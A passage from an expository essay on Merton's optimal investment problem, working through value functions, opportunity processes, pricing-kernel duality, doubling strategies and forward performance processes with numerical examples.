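| 1½ | 9% | 13.5% | −4.5% | 6% | $63.76 |

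Holding only cash or only stock costs the investor 1.5% a year. The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors cost little. At 40% or 60% in stock she loses 0.06% a year. This helps an investor who doesn't know the mean return exactly. If the true excess return were 4%, her best fraction in stock would be a third, and holding half would cost her about 0.17% a year.

The charge for risk is half of relative risk aversion times the variance of the portfolio. Moehle and Boyd (2021), in *A Certainty Equivalent Merton Problem*, use it to replace the random problem with a riskless one that has the same value function and the same best policy. The investor plans as if returns were certain but lower than their mean, by an amount that grows with the risk she takes. At the best holding here, she would plan for a certain 3% on the stock instead of an average of 6%, so half her wealth in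 stock gives the 1.5% in the table. The equivalence still holds if means and variances change over time in a known way. For extensions where it fails, they suggest solving the riskless problem anyway, acting on the first step of the solution and solving again when new forecasts arrive, although this policy is generally not optimal.

### Consumption and an endless horizon

In Merton's original problem the investor also consumes before the final date, so the sum of the utility received so far and the value of the remaining wealth must have a drift no greater than zero. Merton found that the best fraction in stock is still μ/(σ²R), whatever the investor's wealth and age. Paul Samuelson had proved a discrete-time version in a companion paper. Merton attributes the result to constant relative risk aversion, which makes attitudes to risk independent of wealth, and to price changes that are independent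 over time.

With no final date, the best consumption is also a constant share of wealth. Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2020), in *An elementary approach to the Merton problem*, derive this result by computing the value of every plan that holds a constant fraction of wealth in stock and consumes a constant share, then finding the best fraction and share. If the investor with R = 3 discounts utility at 3% a year, she consumes 2% of her wealth a year. If she may hold only cash, the best share is 1%, and she needs about $283 to be as well off as with $100 and access to the stock.

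Holding the wrong portfolio can in principle raise or lower an investor's consumption. *Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024) separates two effects. She is poorer in certainty-equivalent terms, which lowers her consumption, but her savings also do less for her future consumption, which encourages her to spend now. In the example the first effect is stronger, so the share she consumes halves.

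With an infinite horizon, there is no final date to work backwards from, and Merton's equation has extra solutions that do not solve the investment problem. Merton excludes them with a transversality condition, which requires the expected discounted value of remaining wealth to approach zero over time. Under high risk aversion, the value of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, and some admissible strategies violate the condition. Herdegen and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a small multiple of the optimal wealth process to the utility function. This leaves the optimal investment and consumption unchanged, and they then let the added term shrink to zero. *High risk aversion Merton's problem without transversality conditions* (2025) instead uses the scaling of power utility to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation directly.

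### Changing odds and the opportunity process

The value function has depended only on time and wealth so far because the odds never change. Merton's *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model* (1971) lets mean returns and volatilities depend on prices. The value function then depends on every price as well as on wealth and time, and Merton notes that the equation for it is hard to solve because it is nonlinear and has so many variables. Similarly, in *Optimal Order Placement under a State-Dependent Hawkes Process Limit Order Book model* (2026), the value function of a trader placing orders on an exchange depends on the price, the trader's cash and the number of shares the trader holds. Working backwards also requires the future to depend on the past only through the value function's variables, and some markets have no short list of variables for which this holds.

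For power utility, the investor can avoid the list. Doubling her wealth doubles the final wealth from every strategy, so it multiplies the expected utility of each one by the same number. Nutz (2009), in *The Opportunity Process for Optimal Consumption and Investment with Power Utility*, uses this to write the value of wealth x at time t as

Lₜ × x^(1−R)/(1 − R).

Nutz calls L the opportunity process. It may depend on everything that has happened in the market, but not on the investor's wealth or earlier strategy. At the final date it equals 1, unless her final utility includes a random multiplier. In the two-period example with 2√x, L is 1.125, then 1.0607, then 1. In Merton's problem with a final date, L is the function g(t).

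To see what L does when the odds change, suppose that the stock in the double-or-halve market tends to reverse. In the first period it rises or falls with equal probability. In the second period it rises with probability two-thirds after a fall but only one-third after a rise. After a rise, the stock's average return is zero, so the investor with final utility 2√x holds cash and L = 1. After a fall, her best holding raises expected utility by a factor of 1.2247, so L = 1.2247. In the first period she maximises

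2√x × ½[√(1 + f) + 1.2247√(1 − f/2)].

The best fraction drops from 100% to 71%, although the odds in the first period are unchanged, because she wants more wealth in the case where good opportunities follow. The value of $100 at the start is 22.91. After a rise she has $171.43, with a value of 26.19, and after a fall she has $64.29, with a value of 19.64. These two values average 22.91, so the martingale condition holds.

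An investor with R = 3 does the opposite and raises her stock holding from 16% to 20% of her wealth. Her utility is negative, so a lower L means better opportunities. L is 0.855 after a fall and 1 after a rise. Money matters more to her after a rise, when opportunities are poorer, which is when the stock pays off. A logarithmic investor keeps half her wealth in the stock in the first period, whatever the odds in the second.

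With continuous prices, the local rule in Nutz's paper gives a best fraction of (μ + c/L)/(σ²R), where c is the covariance per year between the stock's return and changes in L. When L is not random, c is zero and the best fraction is Merton's. When prices can jump, the investor maximises a longer expression at each moment and in each state, but she still needs to know only the local behaviour of returns and of L.

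The opportunity process L also determines consumption. If utility has no random multiplier, the investor consumes a share L^(−1/R) of her wealth per year. In the endless-horizon example, L is 125,000, which gives 2%. Nutz proves that restricting the portfolio lowers the share consumed when R is above 1 and raises it when R is below 1.

*The Bellman Equation for Power Utility Maximization with Semimartingales* (Nutz, 2012) shows that if an optimal strategy exists, the local maximum determines the drift of L. This gives an equation for L that we solve backwards from its known final value. L is the smallest solution, but there may be others, so an investor who has found a solution must still check that it belongs to an optimal strategy. Nutz notes that in general markets the existence of an optimal strategy has to be proved by convex duality, a method that works with prices instead of strategies.

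*Multi-Asset Utility Maximization with Jump Signals* (2026) uses the same factorisation for an investor with signals about price jumps. It multiplies the utility of wealth by a process M with unknown drift, applies Itô's formula to the product, and looks for the drift of M that makes the product's largest drift across strategies zero. The method also works for exponential utility, where L no longer multiplies a power of wealth. *Portfolio Exponential Utility Maximization with Jump Signals* (2026) applies the two conditions to a family of processes, one for each strategy. Each process starts from the same number and ends at the utility of its strategy's final wealth. That number is then the best expected utility.

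In *Optimal Merton's Problem under Multivariate Affine Volterra Models with Jumps* (2026), the market depends on its whole past. The drift argument gives a best holding in which one part comes from the reward for risk and another from changes in future opportunities, as in Nutz's rule.

### A value function with a kink

Itô's formula requires a smooth value function, which some problems lack. Suppose an investor counts each dollar up to $100 in full and each dollar above $100 as half a dollar, and that the stock's mean return is zero. Risk can lower her expected utility but never raise it, so she holds cash, and her value function equals her final utility at every earlier date. This function has a kink at $100, so it has no second derivative there. The supermartingale and martingale conditions still hold because they don't involve derivatives, but the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is undefined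 at the kink.

When the value function is not smooth at a point, mathematicians use viscosity solutions, which compare it with smooth functions that touch it there. If a smooth function touches from above, its largest drift must be at least zero, and if it touches from below, its largest drift must be at most zero. The first requirement holds at the investor's kink because the value function does not change with time and holding cash gives a drift of zero. The second holds because no smooth function can touch a downward-bending kink from below.

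*Existence and Uniqueness of Viscosity Solutions for Stochastic Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman Equations* (2026) extends the method to value functions that are random, as they are when the market depends on its whole past. The point where a smooth function touches the value function then depends on the random outcome. The proof requires choosing one such point for each outcome so that the result is a random variable, with well-defined probabilities. A measurable selection theorem guarantees that such a choice exists.

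### Measurable selection and the dynamic programming principle

Proving Bellman's principle raises the same difficulty. In the proof, an investor follows an arbitrary strategy until a later date and then switches to a nearly optimal one. In continuous time, the nearly optimal strategies chosen for infinitely many price histories must combine into one strategy.

*Stochastic Optimal Control with Control-Dependent Diffusion and State Constraints* (2025) describes Bellman's principle as fairly simple to formulate without randomness but highly technical with it. In *Capacities, Measurable Selection & Dynamic Programming Part II*, El Karoui and Tan (2015) attribute much of the difficulty to proving that the set of available strategies depends measurably on the past, and they describe two main ways of dealing with it.

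One way is to assume that the value function is continuous, or nearly so. A continuation that is nearly optimal with $100 is then nearly optimal with $100.01, so the investor needs only a countable list of continuations, one for each small range of wealth. But this requires proving continuity first, and some problems lack it. The other way is to use a measurable selection theorem to choose a nearly optimal continuation for every history, which doesn't require continuity. El Karoui and Tan use this approach and show that it covers several formulations of the control problem.

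*Existence and Uniqueness of Viscosity Solutions for Stochastic Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman Equations* gives an explicit rule for selecting controls. The rule uses a countable list of controls that come arbitrarily close to every possible one. For an investor, these could be all the fractions with finitely many decimal places. At each time and state, the rule selects the first control on the list that is good enough. The controller applies the rule at the start of each short interval and keeps the selected control until the interval ends, so every choice depends only on information already available.

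With power utility, the investor needs no separate choice for each level of wealth, because a strategy that is best with $100 is also best with any other sum once she scales it. In the 2009 paper, Nutz deals with the market's history by comparing continuations in pairs. The investor can follow the first continuation in the cases where it has the higher expected utility and the second in the others, which is at least as good as following either one throughout. Repeating this gives a sequence of strategies whose expected utilities rise to the best attainable value, and the supermartingale condition follows by taking limits. The 2012 paper still needs a selection theorem, because the investor has to choose a best fraction at every moment and in every state. This requires the set of allowed portfolios to be closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary.

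## Checking a proposed optimum with prices, and errors in the check

An investor needs her value function at every date to test a plan with the two conditions. She can also test it using only the final wealth it produces and the prices at which she could have bought other outcomes.

Suppose that in the double-or-halve market she puts in a third of a dollar, borrows another third, and buys stock with both. She has $1 after a rise and nothing after a fall, so a payment of $1 after a rise costs a third of a dollar. A dollar of cash pays $1 either way, so a payment of $1 after a fall costs the other two-thirds. Each case has probability one-half, and dividing each price by its probability gives the pricing kernel H, which is 2/3 after a rise and 4/3 after a fall. The price of any payoff is the expected value of H times the payoff. Over several periods the kernels multiply, so H is 4/9 after two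 rises and 16/9 after two falls.

If she holds a fraction f of her wealth in stock, the kernel times her wealth changes by a factor of (2/3)(1 + f) after a rise and (4/3)(1 − f/2) after a fall. The two factors average 1 for every f, so kernel times wealth is a martingale under every admissible strategy, optimal or not. This holds because every strategy is worth what it costs at market prices.

Marginal utility, the slope U′ of the utility function, tells the strategies apart. A dollar spent on payments after a rise buys $3 there, and a dollar spent on payments after a fall buys $1.50 there. If her wealth would be a after a rise and b after a fall, the first dollar adds ½ × 3U′(a) to expected utility and the second adds ½ × 1.5U′(b). Under the best plan the two are equal, since otherwise she could gain by moving money from one case to the other. So U′(a) is half of U′(b), just as the kernel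 after a rise is half the kernel after a fall. In general, final wealth X must satisfy

U′(X) = yH,

where y is the same number in every case. Schachermayer, in *Optimal Investment in Incomplete Financial Markets*, traces the rule to Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu and identifies y as the marginal utility of initial wealth.

With logarithmic utility, U′(x) = 1/x, so the best final wealth is initial wealth divided by the kernel. Wealth then grows by a factor of 1.5 after a rise and shrinks by a factor of 0.75 after a fall, as in the half-and-half plan found from Bellman's principle. With constant relative risk aversion R, wealth after a rise must be 2^(1/R) times wealth after a fall. For R = ½ the ratio is 4 and the investor holds only stock. For R = 3 the ratio is about 1.26 and she holds about 16% in stock.

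The table applies the test to an investor with $100, two periods and final utility 2√x, whose marginal utility is 1/√x.

| Price moves | Kernel | Final wealth, all in stock | Marginal utility ÷ kernel | Final wealth, half in stock | Marginal utility ÷ kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rises | 0.444 | $400 | 0.1125 | $225 | 0.1500 |
| One of each | 0.889 | $100 | 0.1125 | $112.50 | 0.1061 |
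| Two falls | 1.778 | $25 | 0.1125 | $56.25 | 0.0750 |

The all-stock plan passes, and 0.1125 is the slope at $100 of the value function 2.25√x found by working backwards. The half-and-half plan fails. The last column shows that a dollar spent on the two-rise case adds twice as much expected utility as a dollar spent on the two-fall case, so she can improve the plan by holding more stock.

The rule can also be used to find the plan. Kohn (2011), in *PDE for Finance Notes*, explains that it turns a problem of trading over time into a single choice of final wealth. The investor solves U′(X) = yH for X, sets y so that X costs exactly her initial wealth, and then looks for the trades that produce X. With the stock from Merton's problem, which has an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, the kernel is e^(−0.3W − 0.045t), where W is the Brownian motion. A logarithmic investor's best wealth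 is her initial wealth divided by this kernel, and she produces it by keeping 150% of her wealth in stock. Kohn notes that her final wealth then depends only on the final stock price, so she could instead buy one option with that payoff at the start and never trade again. A single option can replace the trading only in the rare markets where the final kernel depends on the final stock price alone.

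### The inequality behind the test

Moving a dollar between cases shows that the best plan must pass the test. To prove that a plan which passes is the best, take the convex conjugate of the utility function,

C(y) = max [U(x) − xy],

where the maximum runs over wealth x. It is the most utility someone could have left after buying wealth at a cost of y units of utility per dollar. For ln x it is −ln y − 1, and for 2√x it is 1/y. By definition, U(x) ≤ C(y) + xy for every x and y, with equality only when U′(x) = y.

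Let x be initial wealth and X the final wealth of any admissible plan. Applying the inequality in each case, with yH in place of y, and taking expectations gives

E[U(X)] ≤ E[C(yH)] + yE[HX] ≤ E[C(yH)] + xy.

The second step holds because no plan's final wealth costs more than the investor started with. The right-hand side is the same for every plan, so it is an upper bound on the expected utility of every plan. A plan reaches this bound if U′(X) = yH in every case and E[HX] = x, and then no other plan can do better.

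For the logarithmic investor with $100 and one period, y = 0.01 gives a cap of ln 100 + 0.0589, which the half-and-half plan reaches. The cap also limits how much a plan that falls short of it can be losing. An investor with a quarter of her wealth in stock has an expected utility of ln 100 + 0.0448, so she knows she is losing at most 0.0141, even if she hasn't found the best plan. A poor guess for y still gives a valid but looser cap. For example, y = 0.02 raises it by 0.307.

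### Markets with more than one kernel

Suppose that a stock's price can double, halve or stay the same, each with probability one-third. No combination of stock and cash pays out only when the price stays the same, so market prices do not determine the price of such a payment. A kernel that equals 3a after a rise, 3 − 9a after no change and 6a after a fall prices both assets correctly for any a between 0 and 1/3. Each of these kernels gives an upper bound on expected utility. The test has to use the one that gives the lowest bound, which is called the dual-optimal kernel.

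The logarithmic investor's kernel is 2/3, 1 and 4/3. It caps her expected log wealth at ln x + 0.0393, which she reaches by holding half her wealth in stock, multiplying her wealth by 1.5, 1 or 0.75. The kernel ½, 3/2 and 1 also prices stock and cash correctly, but its cap is ln x + 0.0959, which no plan reaches. If she used that kernel in the test, she would reject the best plan.

The dual-optimal kernel depends on the investor. For square-root utility it is 0.680, 0.961 and 1.359. A payment of $1 if the price stays put is therefore worth 33.3 cents to the logarithmic investor and 32.0 cents to the square-root investor. At her own price, an investor is indifferent to adding a small amount of the payment to her best portfolio, as Schachermayer explains. Mark Davis proposed this pricing rule in 1997.

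With infinitely many cases, the dual-optimal kernel may not even price cash correctly. *The Asymptotic Elasticity of Utility Functions and Optimal Investment in Incomplete Markets* (Kramkov and Schachermayer, 1999) gives a one-period example. A $1 stock doubles with probability 90%. Otherwise it ends at 1/n dollars, with probability 10% × 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The price can end arbitrarily close to zero, so an investor who borrows anything to buy stock risks negative wealth. The logarithmic investor would like to borrow but cannot, so she puts everything in stock. Her wealth is then the stock price, and the kernel that matches her marginal utility is one divided by the stock price. The kernel times the stock price is always 1, so the kernel prices the stock correctly. But its expected value is only 0.65, so it prices a dollar of cash at 65 cents.

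In general, the kernel times wealth is a supermartingale for every admissible strategy, and with the dual-optimal kernel it is a martingale for the best strategy. The proof of the cap still holds because it needs only that E[HX] is at most x. Valuing cash at 65 cents creates no free profit, because exploiting it would mean borrowing against the stock. Kramkov and Schachermayer call the riskless bond a "silly investment" in a continuous-time version of the example.

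### When a best plan exists

In a market with finitely many cases, Schachermayer proves that the best plan exists and passes the test if the market allows no riskless profit and marginal utility falls from infinity to zero as wealth rises. In general markets, the best expected utility must also be finite, and the utility function must have an asymptotic elasticity below 1. Asymptotic elasticity is the upper limit, as wealth x grows, of xU′(x)/U(x), the ratio of the utility of one more dollar to the average utility per dollar. It is ½ for √x and 0 for ln x. For a function that equals x/ln x at high wealth, the ratio is 1 − 1/ln x, which is 0.93 at a million dollars and tends to 1, so this function fails the condition.

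Kramkov and Schachermayer prove that an elasticity below 1 guarantees a unique best plan in every market that meets the other conditions. For any utility function with an elasticity of 1, they construct a market with continuous prices in which no best plan exists above a certain wealth. In that market the investor can bet an extra dollar on a rare event and gain almost one unit of expected utility, however rich she is. A rarer event brings the gain closer to one, so she always has a better bet. This is puzzling, as the paper notes, because an extra dollar held as cash would add almost nothing to her utility.

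The elasticity condition covers all markets at once, so it can be stricter than a particular market requires. Kramkov and Schachermayer (2003), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions in the Problem of Optimal Investment*, show that the exact condition for a given market and utility function is that the lowest attainable value of E[C(yH)] is finite for every positive y. Equivalently, the highest attainable expected utility, divided by initial wealth, must tend to zero as initial wealth grows.

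### Local martingales that lose value

In continuous time, zero drift is not enough to establish the martingale condition. Suppose an investor counts every dollar equally and can trade for one year in a stock with a mean return of zero. Her wealth has zero drift whatever she holds, so every strategy would pass a check of the drift alone, including strategies that are not optimal.

Suppose she starts with $100 and at time t holds 1/(1 − t) times her wealth in stock, borrowing the difference. Halfway through the year she holds twice her wealth in stock, and after nine-tenths of the year, ten times. If her wealth falls to $50, she sells everything and keeps the cash. Her wealth never goes negative, since she adjusts the holding continuously, and its drift is always zero. Yet she is certain to end the year with $50. Her bets grow so fast that, if she never sold, the accumulated variance of her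 returns would grow without limit before the year ended. With zero mean return, her wealth would then fall towards zero, so it must reach $50 on the way.

At any moment before the end of the year, her expected wealth is still $100 because of rare, very large gains. The chance that she reaches $10,000 before $50 is about 0.5%, and the chance that she reaches $1 million first is 0.005%. In each calculation, those gains make up half of the average. By the end of the year the stock has taken her to $50 in every case, so her expected wealth is then $50.

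Her wealth is a local martingale, meaning that it becomes a true martingale if stopped at suitable moments, such as when it first reaches $10,000, then $1 million and so on, with these moments eventually falling after the final date. A non-negative local martingale is a supermartingale, so its expected value can fall but not rise. If its expected final value equals its starting value, it is a true martingale. Kramkov and Schachermayer finish their 2003 proof by showing this equality for kernel times wealth. Here the expected final wealth is $50 against a start of $100, so the plan fails.

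The kernel's expected value can fall in the same way. In the continuous-time example from the 1999 paper, the dual-optimal kernel for logarithmic utility starts at 1, and trading ends when it reaches ½ or when an independent process reaches a set level. The kernel's expected final value is 0.75. The logarithmic investor's wealth is one divided by the kernel, so kernel times wealth stays at 1 and her plan still passes the check.

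### Doubling strategies

An investor who can borrow without limit and trade without end can do the reverse and gain for certain. In the double-or-halve market, she buys $1 of stock. If it rises, she has gained $1 and stops. If it falls, she has lost 50 cents and next holds $1.50 of stock, so a rise would still leave her $1 ahead. After each further fall, she holds 1.5 times what she held before the fall. The price is certain to rise eventually, and she then stops $1 ahead. If she started with $1 million of stock, she would gain $1 million in the same way.

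If an investor can use doubling strategies, no plan is optimal, because she can always add one to it. The supermartingale condition and the cap on expected utility both fail, because the gain has a positive price under the pricing kernel but cost her nothing. With a fixed number of trading periods, she may run out of trades before she wins, but in continuous time she can make infinitely many trades in a finite time.

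A lower limit on wealth removes the problem. If she starts with $100 and cannot go below zero, she can afford 11 of these bets. Eleven falls in a row would cost her $85.50, leaving too little to cover a twelfth loss. The chance of that run is 1 in 2,048, but at market prices a dollar paid only after 11 falls costs 1.16 cents. The possible loss is worth 98.8 cents, the same as the gain of $1 in all other cases, so kernel times wealth is a martingale again. Schachermayer credits Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska with the requirement that gains stay above some fixed level.

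The limit is too strict for utility functions that allow negative wealth. An investor with utility −e^(−0.01x) and the stock from Merton's problem does best by holding $150 of stock whatever her wealth. Her losses are unbounded, so this plan breaks every limit. Owen and Žitković (2007), in *Optimal Investment with an Unbounded Random Endowment and Utility-Based Pricing*, instead require her gains to be a supermartingale under every set of market-consistent prices for which the expected conjugate is finite. This rules out the doubling strategy, whose gains start at zero and end at $1, but allows the $150 plan. They prove that a best strategy exists among those that meet this requirement.

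The choice of strategies becomes harder when the investor does not know the probabilities and judges each strategy by the worst of several models. *On Admissible Strategies in Robust Utility Maximization* (Owari, 2011) shows that a best strategy can still satisfy the supermartingale requirement under all the models at once. The main extra condition is that the set of models is time-consistent, meaning that using one model's probabilities up to some date and another's from then on must give a model that is also in the set.

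### Plans that pass for ever and earn nothing

Suppose a gambler can always wait for a better offer, and stopping at date n pays her 1 − 1/n dollars. Until she stops, the value is $1, because she can get as close to that as she likes by waiting longer. If she waits forever, the value stays at $1 and is therefore a martingale, but she earns nothing. If she stops at date 10, she earns 90 cents, and the plan fails the martingale condition because the value drops from $1 to 90 cents. No plan is optimal, because stopping one date later always pays more.

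Dubins and Savage's distinction between thrifty and equalizing strategies separates the two kinds of loss. A plan's expected total at any date is the expected sum of the rewards collected so far and the value still available. *Thrifty and equalizing policies* proves that, when rewards are never negative, this total never rises over time and converges to a limit Λ, which lies between the starting value and what the plan earns. A plan is thrifty if Λ equals the starting value, and equalizing if Λ equals what the plan earns. Its shortfall is the gap between the starting value and Λ plus the gap between Λ and what the plan earns. These gaps are $0 and $1 for waiting forever, and 10 cents and $0 for stopping at date 10.

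Some problems require only one of the two checks. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) covers games in which one player controls a process and the other decides when to stop it. In these games, every strategy of the controlling player is equalizing, so any thrifty strategy for that player is optimal.

The second gap matters to an investor with a target and no deadline. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies how to maximise the chance of reaching a good state before a bad one, and mentions a portfolio that should reach a target before falling below a floor. Suppose an investor has $100, wants $200, and can trade a stock that doubles one time in three and halves otherwise, so its average return is zero. Her best chance of success when her wealth x is below $200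 is x/200, which is one-half at the start. If she holds cash for ever, x/200 stays at one-half, so the plan is thrifty, but she never reaches $200.

She succeeds half the time if she always holds just enough stock for a rise to take her to $200, up to a limit of twice her wealth. Her wealth is then a martingale that stays between $0 and $200 and eventually reaches one of them, and the plan is thrifty and equalizing. Bellman's equation does not distinguish this plan from holding cash, because it also has a false solution in which success is certain from every positive wealth, and holding cash keeps that value constant too. The true value function is the smallest non-negative solution, as Chatterjee and colleagues prove for problems in which every policy reaches one of the two states in finite time.

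A similar check works with prices. *Infinite Horizon Utility Maximisation from Inter-Temporal Wealth* (Monoyios, 2021) considers an investor who receives utility from her wealth at every date for ever. Under the best plan, the expected value of wealth times a suitably discounted kernel tends to zero over time. In Merton's problem with an infinite horizon, the investor with R = 3 consumes 2% of her wealth a year. At today's prices, the wealth she will hold t years from now is worth 100e^(−0.02t) dollars, which is $36.79 for 50 years and $1.83 for 200 years. If she invested the same way but never consumed, it would be worth $100 for every t.

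## Building the next period's utility from today's

An investor who works backwards from a final date has to know at the outset how the market will behave until then. In a ten-year plan, the odds for the tenth year can affect this year's holding. Angoshtari and colleagues consider this impractical over a long horizon, so their investor works forwards. She starts with today's utility and an estimate of the next period's odds, then looks for a utility function for the next date whose value function is today's utility. They call this the inverse investment problem. When the next date arrives, she estimates new odds and solves the problem again, so she never has to name a final date.

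Angoshtari (2022), in *Predictable Forward Performance Processes in Complete Markets*, argues that this is closer to how portfolio managers work. They fit a model to the market, use it for a while and then refit it, so each model covers a much shorter time than the investment lasts. The investor still commits to a type of model, such as one in which a stock has two possible moves each period, but she needs its parameters only up to the next date and does not have to model how they will change.

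Fischer Black had a related idea in a 1968 note. As *Utility theory front to back* (2011) explains, an investor can state how much she would consume at every time and level of wealth, and how she would invest at the start. A consistency condition then links her later investments to these choices.

### Knowing tomorrow's utility today

Angoshtari and colleagues define a predictable forward performance process as a sequence of utility functions U₀, U₁, U₂, … that satisfies the supermartingale and martingale conditions and in which the investor already knows Uₙ at date n − 1. For example, on Monday she knows how she will judge Tuesday's wealth, but she may not yet know how she will judge Wednesday's, which can depend on what happens on Tuesday and on the odds she estimates then.

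Without the extra requirement, an investor's Monday utility would give her almost no guidance on what to do. Suppose that in the double-or-halve market her Monday utility is ln x and her Tuesday utility can depend on how the stock moves. If her Tuesday utility is (4/3) ln x − 0.231 after a rise and (2/3) ln x − 0.231 after a fall, the highest expected Tuesday utility she can reach from wealth x on Monday is ln x. The two conditions therefore hold, and her best plan is to put everything in stock. If it is (2/3) ln x after a rise and (4/3) ln x after a fall, the conditions also hold, but her best plan is to keep everything in cash. The requirement excludes both cases because she does not know on Monday which way the stock will move.

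### The equation for inverse marginal utilities

Suppose the stock price is multiplied by u with probability p and by d otherwise. A payment of $1 after a rise costs q = (1 − d)/(u − d), so the pricing kernel is q/p after a rise and (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a fall.

We want to find U₁, but its inverse marginal utility I₁ is easier to find. For any number y, I₁(y) is the wealth at which the slope of U₁ equals y. I₀ is defined the same way for U₀.

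Under the best plan, the marginal utility of tomorrow's wealth is the kernel times U₀′(x), since today's utility is the value function. Tomorrow's wealth is therefore I₁ of (q/p)U₀′(x) after a rise, and I₁ of (1 − q)/(1 − p) × U₀′(x) after a fall. These two amounts must together cost exactly x. Writing y for the marginal utility after a fall, and dividing the cost by q, gives

I₁(ay) + bI₁(y) = (1 + b)I₀(cy),

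where

- a = (1 − p)q / (p(1 − q)), the marginal utility after a rise as a multiple of that after a fall
- b = (1 − q)/q, the price of a dollar after a fall relative to a dollar after a rise
- c = (1 − p)/(1 − q), today's marginal utility as a multiple of that after a fall.

Angoshtari and colleagues prove that every solution U₁ of the inverse problem satisfies this equation. Conversely, any smooth I₁ that solves it and falls from infinity to zero gives a valid U₁. The investor integrates the inverse of I₁ to get U₁ up to a constant and chooses the constant so that the highest expected utility tomorrow equals her utility today.

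### From 2√x to the next date

In the double-or-halve market, q is a third, so a = ½, b = 2 and c = ¾. The equation becomes

I₁(y/2) + 2I₁(y) = 3I₀(3y/4).

If U₀(x) = 2√x, the slope is 1/√x and I₀(y) = 1/y². The right-hand side is then 16/(3y²). Trying I₁(y) = δ/y² makes the left-hand side 6δ/y², so δ = 8/9. The utility with this inverse marginal is

U₁(x) = √(8/9) × 2√x = 0.943 × 2√x.

Wealth after a rise is I₁(2/(3√x)) = (8/9) × (9/4)x = 2x, and after a fall it is x/2. The investor therefore puts all her wealth into stock, as she did when she worked backwards from 2√x. The table shows a check of the two conditions for a starting wealth of $100, where her utility today is 20.

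| Fraction in stock | Utility after a rise | Utility after a fall | Expected utility | As a share of today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.86 | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.943 |
| ½ | 23.09 | 16.33 | 19.71 | 0.986 |
| 1 | 26.67 | 13.33 | 20.00 | 1 |
| 1½ | 29.81 | 9.43 | 19.62 | 0.981 |
| 2 | 32.66 | 0 | 16.33 | 0.816 |

The shares are the same at every wealth because wealth enters each row only through √x. The all-stock plan gives an expected utility of 20, the highest that any holding can reach.

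The same steps work for other power utilities, and the result is always a multiple of the starting utility. With relative risk aversion R = 3 and U₀(x) = −1/(2x²), the multiplier is 1.039, which lowers the investor's utility because U₀ is negative. An investor who starts with a power utility therefore keeps the same relative risk aversion at every date, however the odds change.

### The algorithm

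At each date n the investor has a utility function Uₙ and some wealth. Angoshtari and colleagues then have her do the following:

1. Estimate u, d and p for the coming period only, and compute q, a, b and c.
2. Solve the equation for Iₙ₊₁, with Iₙ on the right-hand side.
3. Recover Uₙ₊₁ from Iₙ₊₁.
4. Compute the wealth she wants after a rise and after a fall, and hold stock worth the difference divided by u − d.
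5. When the price has moved, go back to step 1 with Uₙ₊₁ and her new wealth.

For trading alone she can skip step 3, since the holding depends only on the inverse marginals.

Suppose the stock tends to reverse, as in the example for the opportunity process. The investor starts with utility 2√x, so she puts everything in stock and uses 0.943 × 2√x as her utility for the next date. After a rise, the stock's average return is zero, so she moves to cash. Then a = 1 and the equation gives I₂ = I₁, so her utility function stays the same. After a fall, the stock rises with probability two-thirds. She borrows to hold 167% of her wealth in stock and multiplies her utility function by a further 0.816 for the following date.

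The investor who worked backwards from 2√x put only 71% in stock in the first period because of the odds in the second. The forward investor settles U₁ before she considers the second period, so good odds after a fall lower the utility she will attach to Wednesday's wealth without making Tuesday's wealth more valuable to her.

### Several continuations

The equation may not have a unique solution. Under the best plan, marginal utility moves in proportion to the kernel. The kernel times wealth is a martingale, so marginal utility times wealth is also a martingale. The value of this product today is the average of its two possible values tomorrow.

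For logarithmic utility this product is 1 at every wealth, so tomorrow's two values must average 1. In the double-or-halve market, marginal utility after a fall is always twice what it is after a rise. One solution has a product of 1 everywhere, which gives U₁(x) = ln x − 0.0589. But the product could also be 1.1 at one level of marginal utility, 0.9 at twice that level, 1.1 again at four times, and so on. Angoshtari and colleagues give a family of such solutions, and for this market one of them is

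I₁(y) = [1 + 0.1 sin(π log₂ y)]/y.

This function decreases smoothly from infinity to zero, so it belongs to a valid utility function. That utility never differs from ln x − 0.0589 by more than 0.022, which is equivalent to about 2% of wealth. But the investor behaves quite differently from a logarithmic investor. She puts 60% in stock if she has $100, 40% if she has $200 and 60% again if she has $400. Her holding ranges from 35% to 65% over all wealth levels, because the best holding depends on the curvature of the utility function. Her relative risk aversion varies from about 0.7 to 1.8, while a logarithmic investor's is always 1.

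With either function, the highest expected utility from any starting wealth x is ln x. An investor who knows only that her utility today is ln x therefore cannot tell from the two conditions whether to hold 50% or 60% in stock.

### A utility with no continuation

Suppose she adopts the oscillating utility on Tuesday and the odds stay the same. Then no utility for Wednesday is consistent with it. At some level of marginal utility, Tuesday's product of wealth and marginal utility is 1.1, and at twice that level it is 0.9. Wednesday's products must therefore average 1.1 over one pair of marginal utilities and 0.9 over the next pair up. The two pairs share their middle value, so the product at the highest of the three marginal utilities must be 0.4 lower than at the lowest. The same drop occurs each time marginal utility quadruples. After at most six drops the product is negative, which would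 require negative wealth.

A starting utility can have no continuation, and an investor who picks the wrong one of several continuations can have none one period later. If the market never changed, the plain logarithm would be the only choice that could be continued indefinitely. If the odds change, the oscillating utility can be continued a little longer. For example, if the stock rose with probability 60% in the second period, a continuation would exist, with oscillations about a quarter larger.

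Angoshtari explains that computing today's utility from tomorrow's involves averaging the inverse marginal over the possible values of the kernel. Going the other way requires undoing that average, and such problems often have no solution or more than one. If the averaging exactly cancels an oscillation in tomorrow's utility, today's utility is the same with or without it.

### What restores uniqueness

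The square-root investor does not face this choice. The equation would still hold if she added an oscillating term of size 1/y to her solution 8/(9y²), but her wealth would then be negative at some levels of marginal utility, because when she is poor, y is large and 1/y is much bigger than 1/y². For the investor with R = 3, the same thing happens when she is rich. The solution and the oscillation have the same size at every wealth only for the logarithmic investor.

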